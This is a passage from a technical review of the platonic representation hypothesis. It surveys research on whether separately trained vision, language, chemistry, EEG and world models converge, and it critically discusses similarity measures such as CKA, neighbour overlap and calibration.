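6. If *T* is no higher than *τ*, the calibrated score is 0. Otherwise it is (*T* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), so a perfect score remains 1.

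Step 3 has to include taking the maximum over layer pairs, because when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair separately and then took the highest result, the score still rose with depth.

Suppose two small models have a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, and two larger models have a CKA of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65. The larger models have the higher raw score but the lower calibrated score, at 0.14 compared with 0.20 for the small models. This kind of correction removed most of the upward trend in CKA between vision and language models, but not the trend in neighbour overlap.

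CKA already had a correction for the width problem, which *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies. Calibration by shuffling gives closely matching results, and it also works for other scores without a new formula and can handle the maximum over layers.

The procedure assumes exchangeability, which means that if the two models were unrelated, the true pairing would be statistically no different from a random one. This can fail when the inputs come in groups, such as ten frames from each of 100 videos. Two models might both place the frames of each video close together but arrange the videos in unrelated ways. Shuffling individual frames breaks up the groups, so the true pairing would still score higher than almost every shuffled one. To avoid this, one can shuffle whole videos or shuffle frames only within each video,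 depending on whether the question is about how the models arrange the videos or the frames within them.

Calibration also needs enough inputs. In the six-point example, one shuffle in 15 keeps all three pairs together and gives an overlap of 1. That is more than 5% of shuffles, so even a perfect score would normally be calibrated to 0.

A calibrated score above 0 means that two representations agree more than expected by chance, but the agreement needn't come from training. Almost any network, even an untrained one, is likely to place two nearly identical photographs close together. Shuffling separates such pairs, so the agreement they produce counts as above chance. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero for two unrelated random networks given the same inputs, but those inputs were random numbers without the structure of real photographs. To address this problem,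 *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* uses regression to remove the effect of similarities among the inputs from CKA and RSA.

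## Do separately trained networks agree on the same kind of input?

Separately trained networks that take the same kind of input usually agree well above chance, and in several fields the more capable networks agree more. The cause is harder to establish because capable networks often share training data and architecture too. The best evidence of a shared shape comes from text encoders, where researchers have translated one model's representations into another's without knowing which texts correspond.

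### Early experiments

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image networks of the same design on ImageNet from different random starting weights. All four reached just under 59% accuracy. The researchers then paired each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activity correlated best with its own. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so the networks shared a core of features but each had some that the other lacked. Groups of neurons often covered the same few directions of variation even when the individual neurons didn't match.

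Other researchers used model stitching. As Huh and colleagues recount, Lenc and Vedaldi found in 2015 that a network trained on ImageNet could be joined to one trained on Places-365, a collection of scene photographs, and still perform well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Bansal and colleagues later found that networks trained without labels were compatible with networks trained with them. However, Smith and colleagues showed that a trained connecting layer can join networks that have learned quite different things, so this evidence is weaker than it once seemed.

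Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2022, need no trained stitch. One chooses some reference inputs *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*k*</sub>, called anchors, and describes every other input *z* by its similarity to each of them. If *E*(*z*) is the network's representation of *z*, the relative representation is the list

sim(*E*(*z*), *E*(*a*<sub>1</sub>)), …, sim(*E*(*z*), *E*(*a*<sub>*k*</sub>)),

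where sim is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Rotating or rescaling a representation doesn't change these cosines, so two networks that differ only in those ways give each input the same list. Huh and colleagues report that this allowed an encoder trained in one language, such as English, to work with a decoder trained in another, such as French. The method still needs some anchors with known counterparts, such as sentences and their translations.

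### Seventy-eight vision models

These studies show that networks can be compatible, but the platonic representation hypothesis predicts a trend. To test this, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that varied in architecture, training objective and training data. They measured neighbour overlap on images from Places-365. They also tested each model on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which measures how well a model's representations transfer to a varied set of new image tasks.

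*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* then grouped the models by how many VTAB tasks they could solve and averaged the overlap between models within each group. The groups that solved more tasks had higher overlap. On a map that placed similar models close together, the capable models formed a tight cluster and the weak ones were scattered.

The trend fits the hypothesis, but the study didn't vary one factor at a time. If the most capable models more often shared training images, an architecture or an objective, that would also make them agree more. Li, Vu and colleagues' experiments with overlapping datasets show that shared data can raise similarity by itself. A stronger test would compare models that share training data with equally capable models that don't, and measure whether agreement still rises with ability in both groups.

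### Translating between text encoders without pairs

A text encoder turns a passage into a single vector, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Two encoders usually give the same passage unrelated vectors, but with enough passages embedded by both, one can train a map from one encoder's vectors to the other's.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that learns to translate between two encoders' vectors without paired examples. It receives one collection of vectors from each encoder, computed from different texts, and has to learn the translation from the shapes of the two collections alone. The paper proposes a "strong" version of the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that a translation can be learned this way between any networks with the same objective and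 modality, even if their architectures and training data differ.

For each encoder, vec2vec has one small network that maps vectors into a shared space and another that maps them back out. To translate from encoder 1 to encoder 2, it uses the way in for encoder 1 and the way out for encoder 2. Call this translation *F*<sub>1</sub>, and the reverse translation *F*<sub>2</sub>. Training combines four losses:

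- The adversarial loss uses extra networks that learn to tell translated vectors from real ones. The loss is high when they succeed, so translated vectors have to be distributed like real ones. A similar test applies to vectors from the two encoders in the shared space.
- The reconstruction loss penalises any change to a vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own encoder's space.
- The cycle-consistency loss is the average of ‖*F*<sub>2</sub>(*F*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)) − *x*‖<sup>2</sup>, which is zero if translating a vector there and back returns the original.
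- The vector space preservation loss keeps the inner products between translated vectors consistent with those in the target space.

These losses can't always identify the right translation. Suppose each encoder produced only seven vectors, one for each day of the week, evenly spaced around a circle. A translation that turned Monday into Tuesday, Tuesday into Wednesday and so on would satisfy all four losses. The method can succeed only if the two collections have enough irregularities in common to rule out such mistakes.

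Separately trained networks apparently do agree on the same kind of input. Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million short passages from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. To test a translator, they used it to translate the vector of a new passage and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real vectors in the target space belonged to the same passage.

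Three of the five main encoders (GTE, E5 and Stella) are built on the same underlying model, BERT. Matching vectors between these three already worked at least 99% of the time without translation, so translations between them are little evidence of convergence. The first three rows of the table cover the other 14 translation directions, where matching almost never worked without translation. The last row covers translations between the five encoders and CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text.

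| Test | Candidates | Lowest accuracy | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New passages from Natural Questions | 8,192 | 82% | 98% | 100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53% | 96% | 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1% | 13% | 60% |
| To or from CLIP, Natural Questions | 8,192 | 0% | 20% | 72% |

This is strong evidence that the encoders share structure, because a random guess would be right once in 8,192 attempts. But it doesn't show that their representations are the same. The translated vectors were close enough to the correct ones to identify them, but still some distance away. The average cosine between a translated GTE vector and the correct vector from GTR, an encoder built on a different model, was 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. A baseline that almost never picked the right passage scored 0.70.

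At least one pair of encoders, GTE and E5, represents medical records similarly, despite the poor translation results. A record's GTE vector was closest to the right E5 vector 98% of the time without translation, but only 54% of the time after it. The drop came from the translator, which was trained on Wikipedia passages.

Training was also unreliable between unrelated encoders. Only three of 15 runs from different random starting weights reached 80% accuracy within a fixed number of steps, compared with 14 of 15 between related encoders. Jha and colleagues used the best of several runs for their main results. Removing any one of the cycle-consistency loss, the vector space preservation loss or the adversarial test in the shared space reduced the accuracy of GTE-to-GTR translation from 91% to about zero. The method also needs a lot of data. With a million GTR vectors, accuracy was 1% with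 10,000 GTE vectors and 81% with 50,000.

A simpler method, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), seems to avoid most of the instability. It centres each collection, scales every vector to length 1 and sorts the vectors into clusters. It then pairs one encoder's clusters with the other's so that the similarities between clusters match as closely as possible. It uses these pairs to find approximate matches between individual vectors, fits a rotation to the matches, and repeats both steps to improve the result. Dar reports that the method is at least as accurate as vec2vec, while running on an ordinary processor and using 60,000 vectors instead of two million.

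Dar's result is better evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis than the original result, because the final map is linear and close to a rotation. A rotation can't compensate for differences in shape the way a flexible translator could, so if a map close to a rotation is enough to translate between the encoders, their kernels must already be similar after centring and scaling.

Translation between languages is harder. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) tried a different unpaired method on five English and five Chinese sentence encoders, using sentences from TED talks, and it failed on 15 of the 25 pairs. Maps fitted using known translations scored better on the method's own objective than the maps it had found without pairs (0.324 against 0.304), so the search had missed a better solution. But when the paper tried to match molecules with text, the objective didn't favour the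 correct map, so a better search wouldn't have helped. A failed translation alone doesn't show which of these problems occurred.

Unpaired translation also creates a security risk, because someone with a leaked database of embeddings can learn about the original texts without access to the encoder.

### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

Physics and chemistry offer a test in which different models describe the same objects. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models. Some took the 3D positions of atoms as input, others took strings of characters that record which atoms are bonded, and the rest included protein models and general language models. They measured similarity mainly with a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models.

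Models of small molecules agreed to some extent even when one read text strings and the other read atomic positions. The molecules in this dataset were close to their most stable shapes, so their bonds largely determined the positions. Protein models that read sequences and those that read structures agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best comparable pairs for small molecules. General language models also agreed strongly with specialised chemistry models when both read the same strings. Some of that agreement may come from the strings, since almost any model that reads text will probably represent two strings similarly if they share many characters.

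Edamadaka and colleagues then tested whether more accurate models are also more alike. On materials from the OMat24 dataset, models that predicted energy more accurately were more similar to the best model, UMA Medium. The trend also appeared within families of models. But UMA and only some of the other models had OMat24 in their training data, and training on it could make a model both more accurate on these materials and more similar to UMA. The researchers also found that, on familiar materials, two models with different architectures and the same training data were more alike than two with the same architecture and different data.

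One model, MACE-OFF, didn't follow the trend. It predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it had settled on a representation that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and note that it did worse than Orb V3 on a more varied benchmark. That may be right, but this kind of explanation calls for caution, because if we dismiss every accurate model that differs from the others as not general enough, no model could be evidence against convergence.

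Edamadaka and colleagues also gave the materials models large molecules from another dataset, OMol25, which differed greatly from most of their training data. Nearly all of the models did badly, yet they agreed more than they had on familiar materials by measures that cover the whole dataset, though less about close neighbours. The models now grouped by architecture instead of training data. The researchers conclude that the representations had collapsed into similar forms that lacked important chemical information.

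Weak models can therefore disagree with each other on familiar inputs and agree on unfamiliar ones. A high similarity score doesn't by itself show that models have found the structure of reality, because the models may be missing the same things. Interpreting the score requires a separate measure of what the models can do.

### World models

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change after an action, such as how a rope will move when a robot pushes it. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built several world models with the same type of predictor but different image encoders, which they kept fixed during training. Six of the encoders were transformers (four sizes of DINOv2, one SigLIP and one MAE), and the seventh was a ResNet, which is a convolutional network.

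The researchers chose the predictor trained on the smallest DINOv2 encoder as a reference because it was the best planner overall. They measured every other predictor's neighbour overlap with it during ten rounds of training in five simulated environments. The predictors trained on SigLIP and MAE started out different from the reference and mostly became more similar to it, while the one trained on ResNet stayed different.

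To test whether the predictors had only preserved similarities between the encoders, the researchers compared the encoders with each other directly. After one round of training, the predictors usually agreed with each other less than the encoders did, but their agreement often rose by the tenth round. The predictors didn't generally become more similar to their own encoders over the same period, so the later rise doesn't look like a return to the encoders' geometry. This suggests that learning to predict the same environment made the predictors more similar to each other.

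Performance seems to explain less of the agreement than being in the same model family does. In a maze task, the SigLIP model and the reference succeeded every time, while the three larger DINOv2 models succeeded in 72% to 74% of attempts. Yet those DINOv2 models were the most similar to the reference. The models' broad order of similarity stayed the same with up to 50 rounds of training, but similarity didn't rise steadily. Since all the predictors had the same architecture, the experiment can't show whether different kinds of predictor would converge.

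### Models of brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and some networks now learn from thousands of hours of these recordings. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 such networks from five families, using EEG recordings of six people watching 180 minutes of the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, divided into ten-second windows.

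The researchers set the baseline by shifting one network's whole sequence in time relative to the other's, which keeps each sequence smooth but breaks the match between them. Shuffling the windows one by one would have set the baseline too low, as it would for frames of the same video, because consecutive windows tend to be similar. Against this stricter baseline, all 78 comparisons between networks from different families were above chance on neighbour overlap, and 75 were above chance on CKA.

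They measured ability by how accurately one could predict standard properties of the EEG signal, such as its power in different frequency bands, from a network's representation. Within families, networks that did better agreed more with networks from other families, on both neighbour overlap (*p* = 0.003) and CKA (*p* = 0.007). The number of parameters didn't consistently predict agreement. The study is small, and its measure of ability may produce some of the trend, because if the same signal properties are easy to predict from two representations, the two already have those properties in common.

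Waehner and colleagues also compared the EEG networks with vision and language models that processed the same episodes. In one family of EEG networks, larger networks had more neighbour overlap with the vision model DINOv2, but they also had more overlap after shifting, so agreement above chance didn't consistently increase with size. EEG networks that scored higher on signal properties had higher CKA with language models, but not consistently higher neighbour overlap.

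### Comparisons with brains

Huh and colleagues suggest that brains and networks should converge because both have to find the structure behind images, text and sounds. Most tests of this idea compare a language model with brain recordings from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 such studies published since 2023.

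In 22 of the studies, researchers gave people and models the same material, such as a recorded story and its text. They then trained a linear map to predict each person's brain activity from the model's representations. Blood flow lags behind brain activity by several seconds, so many of the studies used the model's representations from a range of earlier moments. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity.

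A high brain score shows that a linear map can predict brain activity from the model, but not that the two have the same kernel. The map can stretch some directions and discard others, and it runs only from model to brain. Brain scores are therefore closer to model stitching than to the agreement that Huh and colleagues measure between networks. A few of the studies used RSA instead, which compares distances.

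Larger language models often have higher brain scores. One study in the review found that scores rise roughly with the logarithm of model size, and two others also found that larger models did better. But larger models usually have wider layers, which give the linear map more features for predicting brain activity. Lin and colleagues, also in the review, controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and width. The advantage of larger models then shrank or reversed, and training sometimes contributed less in larger models. This is the most serious challenge to the trend, because a higher score in a larger model may reflect wider layers rather than a better representation.

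The evidence on training is also mixed:

- Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Further training improved word prediction but not the match.
- Merlin and Toneva found that some of the match remained after they accounted for word-level information and the accuracy of next-word prediction.
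- Training models to follow instructions on many tasks raised brain scores by an average of 6% in a study of 25 models. Another study found no significant benefit after controlling for size.
- Meek and colleagues trained models on moral reasoning or directly on fMRI recordings, and neither consistently improved the match.

López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies support the prediction that larger and more capable models match the brain better. This seems too generous, given the results on width and the early plateau in training. In an earlier review of more than 30 studies, Karamolegkou and colleagues called the evidence inconclusive, though they reported that the match improved modestly with model size.

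Even a clear trend among language models could have another explanation. These models learn from text that people wrote, so they could come to resemble human brains by learning how people describe the world, rather than by arriving independently at the same picture of it. Vision networks trained on photographs avoid some of this problem, but their training data still depends on what people choose to photograph. Huh and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Conwell and colleagues as finding that training data has a large effect on how well a network matches the brain.

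## Do vision and language models converge?

A vision model and a language model represent the same pairs of things as similar much more often than chance would predict, but much less often than two vision models do. Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that this agreement grows as models improve. Researchers mostly accept each other's measurements, but they disagree about how detailed the agreement must be to count as convergence and whether it is still growing.

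### Images and their captions

Huh and colleagues ran vision models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and language models on the captions. They measured neighbour overlap between the models with *k* = 10 and kept the highest score from any pair of layers. They rated each language model by how well it predicted ordinary web text.

Overlap between vision and language models rose roughly linearly with language ability, and was also higher for better vision models. Language models that overlapped more with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions, did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. CLIP, which is trained on captioned images, overlapped more with language models than the other vision models did, but lost some of this overlap after further training to classify ImageNet photographs.

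The trend was clear, but the overlap reached only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an image's ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated models would share an average of about 0.1 neighbours. More detailed captions raised the overlap, so part of the shortfall came from information the captions left out.

### What calibration removes

The better language models were also wider and deeper, so model size was an obvious alternative explanation. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all. The widest layers had eight times as many neurons as there were images, and at that width even unrelated representations get a high CKA. The researchers calibrated each score against shuffled captions and measured how closely the scores followed language ability before and after calibration.

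| Score | What it compares | Correlation with language ability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Whole kernels | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Whole arrangements, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | Which inputs are neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA | Kernels, counting only shared neighbours | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

They also tried a version of CKA that responds only to short distances, and found no agreement after calibration. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart the neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. This claim is weaker than the platonic one, because two models with the same kernel must also have the same neighbours.

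There is no good evidence here that whole kernels converge, but a correlation of 0.45 isn't zero, so it isn't evidence against convergence either. Gröger and colleagues make the same point.

The pattern was similar for video. Calibrated CKA between language models and four sizes of VideoMAE, a video model, showed no trend with size. Neighbour overlap rose with the size of the language model, but only for the two larger video models. The smaller video models seemed to limit agreement regardless of the language model.

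### Fifteen million images

With only 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the set contains two cars, the vision model and the language model will probably both pair them, however else their representations differ. In a set with thousands of cars, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be one photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it might be one whose caption names the same make. The two models would then disagree, even though both matches are reasonable.

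Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by keeping the original 1,024 images as queries and looking for their neighbours in much larger sets. The neighbours were closer in a set of a million Wikipedia images. The average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 rose from 0.80 to 0.91, and the average for captions in the language model OpenLLaMA rose from 0.50 to 0.76. The largest set had 15 million images from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web.

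| Neighbours counted | Overlap with 1,024 images | Overlap with 15 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

Most of the matches that remained in the larger sets were near-duplicates the researchers had failed to remove, such as two crops of the same picture offset by a few pixels.

As the set of images grew, the measured overlap went from about 14 times chance to about 12,000 times chance, because the overlap expected by chance fell to about 0.0000007 with 15 million images. Koepke and colleagues reply that this is beside the point, because two identical representations would agree on the ten nearest neighbours however many images there were. An overlap under 1% can be far above chance and still be far from convergence.

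Their best evidence is a comparison with pairs of models of the same kind, which kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the sets of a million and 15 million images. Agreement between two sizes of OpenLLaMA is to be expected, since the same developers made both. But DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder also agreed, despite having different training objectives. Fine distinctions between images are therefore stable enough for two vision models to share, but language models don't share them.

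The overlap between images and captions stayed level as the set grew when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the set as neighbours, which is 10 neighbours for 1,024 images and 10,000 for a million. In the set of a million, the link with language ability appeared when they counted 10,000 neighbours but not when they counted 10. Huh and colleagues therefore found a trend in broad agreement, roughly at the level of categories. This also affects the Aristotelian hypothesis, because the "local" neighbourhoods in that study were the nearest 1% of a small set.

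Audio and video gave similar results. Koepke and colleagues compared the language model Gemma 2 with a video model and an audio model, using up to 100,000 captioned clips of each kind. Overlap at *k* = 10 fell as the sets grew, while overlap at 1% stayed level. Better language models aligned slightly more with the video model but no more with the audio model, possibly because the audio captions were short.

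### Newer language models

The platonic representation hypothesis also predicts that language models released after 2024 should agree with vision models even more than earlier ones do. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models on the original 1,024 images. They fitted a straight line relating benchmark score to overlap with DINOv2 for the models from the 2024 study, then checked how well it predicted the overlap for newer and stronger models.

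They report the result as *R*<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are only as accurate as predicting the group's average for every new model, and negative if they are less accurate.

| Measure of language ability | *R*<sup>2</sup> for newer models |
|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) and HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.49 and 0.30 |
| ARC, MMLU, GSM8K and LogiQA2 (knowledge, mathematics and logic) | −1.75 to −0.58 |

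On the knowledge and reasoning tests, newer models had less overlap than the line predicted, as if agreement had levelled off. The line fit no better when the researchers left out models with extra training in following instructions or reasoning, or when they used larger versions of DINOv2. The old trend partly continued on the other two tests, but those tests no longer separate the best models well, and the trend did not hold there either when the researchers used calibrated CKA or RSA instead of neighbour overlap.

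A negative *R*<sup>2</sup> means that the old line predicts the new models poorly, but agreement may still be growing. For example, if the line predicted overlaps of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 for three new models and the actual values were 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16, *R*<sup>2</sup> would be strongly negative even though overlap was still rising.

The captions may also be a cause. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on three sets of captioned images. It measured the language models' ability with MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

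| Captions | Correlation between MMLU score and overlap | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M (short, written by a model) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia (short, noisy) | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI (long, detailed, written by people) | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth of the length | 0.59 | 0.005 |

The trend was strongest with the careful captions, and it mostly held when a language model cut them to a tenth of their length. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, and a short caption seems to be enough if it includes the right details. Scores on ARC, a science test, correlated even more strongly with overlap (0.73), while scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, showed no significant correlation. That seems reasonable, since knowing what things look like helps little with arithmetic.

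These results weaken but don't refute the claim that agreement has levelled off. Herbst and colleagues measured a single correlation across old and new models, and weak older models such as BLOOMZ could account for much of it. They didn't test whether a line fitted to the older models would predict the newer ones. They also used 1,024 images with ten neighbours, so they too measured a trend in broad agreement.

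With good captions, the overlap between separately trained vision and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. The vision-language overlap was also higher than that between CLIP's own image and text encoders, which learned from paired data. This is less impressive than it sounds, because CLIP learns to match each image with its own caption, and that task doesn't directly reward giving the two the same neighbours.

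Measured convergence also depends on the choice of images. Hosseini, Cheung and Fedorenko (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, sorted images by how well several vision models agreed about them. Agreement between vision and language models was up to twice as high for the images that the vision models agreed on. A study with many such images would therefore find more convergence than a study of the same models with few.

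### Several captions for one image

All these experiments pair each image with one caption, although a photograph can have many good descriptions and a description can fit many photographs. Koepke and colleagues relaxed the pairing with two collections, one with 11 generated captions for each real image and the other with 12 generated images for each text prompt. They counted a match whenever two neighbours came from the same source, even if they weren't the exact pair.

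Neighbour overlap fell as the set of captions or images grew, even when neighbours were defined as the nearest 1% of the set. This needn't mean that the models disagree, because overlap can also fall when one side has more near-copies than the other. Suppose every prompt has 12 images and one caption. The nearest neighbours of a picture of a red bicycle are probably the other 11 pictures of it. The caption's nearest neighbours have to come from other prompts, so the two lists differ.

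Koepke and colleagues therefore attribute the fall to a fault in the score. When they let the number of neighbours vary with the density of the data around each image, the score stayed level. Still, the test shows that the published overlaps depend on neatly paired images and text, which real data rarely has.

The pairing also matters in theory. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures, which predict one view's representation from another's. It claims to prove that an image network and a text network learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the pairs of views used to train each relate the same states of the world. It also reports closer agreement between text and vision representations than language models with 70 billion parameters achieve. If these results hold, the choice of training pairs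 could matter more than model size.

### Where the disagreement lies

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, where every photograph belongs to a labelled class, to find out what the two kinds of model do share. They had Google's Gemini model describe each image in up to 500 words, and compared DINOv2's representations of the images with 12 language models' representations of the descriptions. Their yardstick, which they call the vision ceiling, was the agreement between two vision models on the same images.

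| Comparison | Agreement between vision and language, as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA, all images | 83–92% |
| RSA, all images | 51–58% |
| RSA, images within one class | 77–85% |
| RSA, class averages | About 84% (0.79 against 0.94) |

CKA is high because it depends mostly on a few large directions of variation. When the researchers reduced each representation to its three largest directions, which carry 80% of the weight in CKA, the RSA between vision and language was 0.75. As they added the smaller directions back, the RSA fell to 0.55. Representations from two models of the same kind remained similar as those directions were added, so the smaller directions contain real information that vision and language models organise differently.

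Neighbour overlap seems to need more than three directions. The language models' representations have 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions, and Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 were enough to preserve the overlap on the Wikipedia images. Compressing the representations much further destroyed it.

Koepke and colleagues sum up their results as coarse agreement and fine disagreement. This fits the experiments with larger sets well, but the ImageNet table less well. Vision and language models came reasonably close to the ceiling both when ordering images within a class, a fine distinction, and when ordering the class averages, a coarse one. They did worst on all the images together, where nearly every pair comes from two different classes. The models may disagree about how individual images compare across classes. For example, they might disagree about whether a photograph of a dog on a beach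 is closer to one of a ship or one of a wolf in a forest. Averaging each class removes such differences, because most photographs of dogs aren't taken on beaches.

The gap might also come from information missing from the descriptions. Agreement rose with longer descriptions but stopped rising between 100 and 250 words, which Koepke and colleagues take as a sign that the models organise the same information differently. This is fairly convincing, but Gemini wrote all the descriptions. If it tends to leave out something that vision models rely on, such as the exact layout of a scene, longer descriptions may not supply it.

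Agreement about categories can still be enough for directions found in one model to influence another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found, for each word or image class, the direction in a model's hidden layer that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word or class. Using nearly 600 class names, they fitted a rotation between the directions in a language model and those in ImageNet classifiers trained without text, then tested it on 120 other classes. Adding a word's rotated direction to a classifier's hidden layer raised the score of the matching class above almost all others, and the reverse also worked. They had left close relatives of the test classes out of the fit, so the rotation couldn't succeed just by copying a similar class. The result shows that the two kinds of model arrange categories in roughly the same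 way, but the experiment didn't test how they arrange different photographs of the same category.

### Shared links and unshared distances

You et al. objected to the Aristotelian hypothesis because CKA both covers the whole dataset and depends on distances, and either property might explain why the trend in CKA faded. They therefore repeated the test with minimum spanning trees, which cover the whole dataset but ignore distances.

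After calibration, the overlap between trees was significantly above chance for all 204 of the same model pairs. It generally grew with model size, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the pairs was 0.968. You and colleagues conclude that shared relations extend beyond local neighbourhoods.

They then checked distances. They divided each model's distances by a typical large distance, so that the overall scale didn't matter, and gave each shared link the weight

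exp(−|log(*d*<sub>A</sub>/*d*<sub>B</sub>)| / *τ*),

where *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> are its lengths in the two models and *τ* sets how much mismatch is acceptable. The second column of the table shows what this does to a link that is 10% longer in one model. The last two columns show how much of the original agreement remained on average.

| *τ* | Weight of a link with a 10% mismatch | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
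|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You et al. take this as evidence that models share relations but not distances. The fall to 5% or 6% looks dramatic because, at that setting, a link counts for little unless its lengths match to within about 1%. Shared links that differed in length by 10% to 20% on average would give roughly the results in all three rows. That difference is modest, but distances in high-dimensional representations often vary so little that unrelated models might match almost as well.

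The advantage of larger models shrank as the researchers required closer agreement on distances, whether they compared neighbours or trees. It also shrank when they replaced straight-line distance with an estimate of distance along a curved surface. They found the same weakening in 143 pairs of video and text models. Larger models therefore seem to agree more about which inputs are linked, without a comparable gain in agreement about how long the links are.

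### Ordering the tests by strength

Shi and colleagues replied to all of these studies in October 2026. They argue that the studies reach different conclusions partly because they apply tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first must also pass the second. From strongest to weakest, two models might have

1. identical distances between all inputs
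2. proportional distances, which is what a CKA of exactly 1 requires
3. the same order of all distances, from shortest to longest
4. the same ranking of the other inputs by their distance from each input
5. the same *k* nearest neighbours for each input.

If two models put all distances in the same order, they must have the same spanning tree. Otherwise, they can share every neighbour without sharing a tree, or the reverse. In the earlier example of six inputs on a line, the two models agreed on every nearest neighbour but on only three of the five links in the tree.

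This ordering shows one weakness of the original argument. The endpoint Huh and colleagues derived for their idealised learners is at the top of the list, but their evidence from real models is at the bottom.

But the ordering holds only for exact agreement, and no pair of real models comes near that. Partial scores can reverse the order. CKA is near the top of the list, yet vision and language models score close to their ceiling on CKA while sharing few close neighbours, because a high but imperfect CKA requires only a few large directions in common. The list therefore helps clarify what each hypothesis claims, but we can't use it to infer a model's score on one test from its score on another.

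Shi and colleagues also answer the three critical studies separately, beginning with calibration. Shuffling the captions gives CKA an average chance level of

√(*P*<sub>A</sub>*P*<sub>B</sub>) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of inputs and *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two layers. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.10 if both layers have 100 effective dimensions and 0.39 if both have 400. It therefore differs from layer to layer, and this causes trouble when researchers calibrate the highest score from any pair of layers. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.40 where chance would give 0.10, and another has 0.45 where chance would also give 0.45. The highest score is 0.45, the highest chance level is 0.45 too, and the calibrated result is about zero. The real agreement in the first pair of layers has disappeared.

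Shi and colleagues measured how raw and calibrated CKA changed with model size in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlations between CKA and language model size, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the chance level. When the researchers instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of each model, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. So Gröger and colleagues' result may depend on searching for the best layer.

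This reopens the question of whether whole kernels converge but doesn't settle it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each in this test, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to hold if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best pair, but it reversed.

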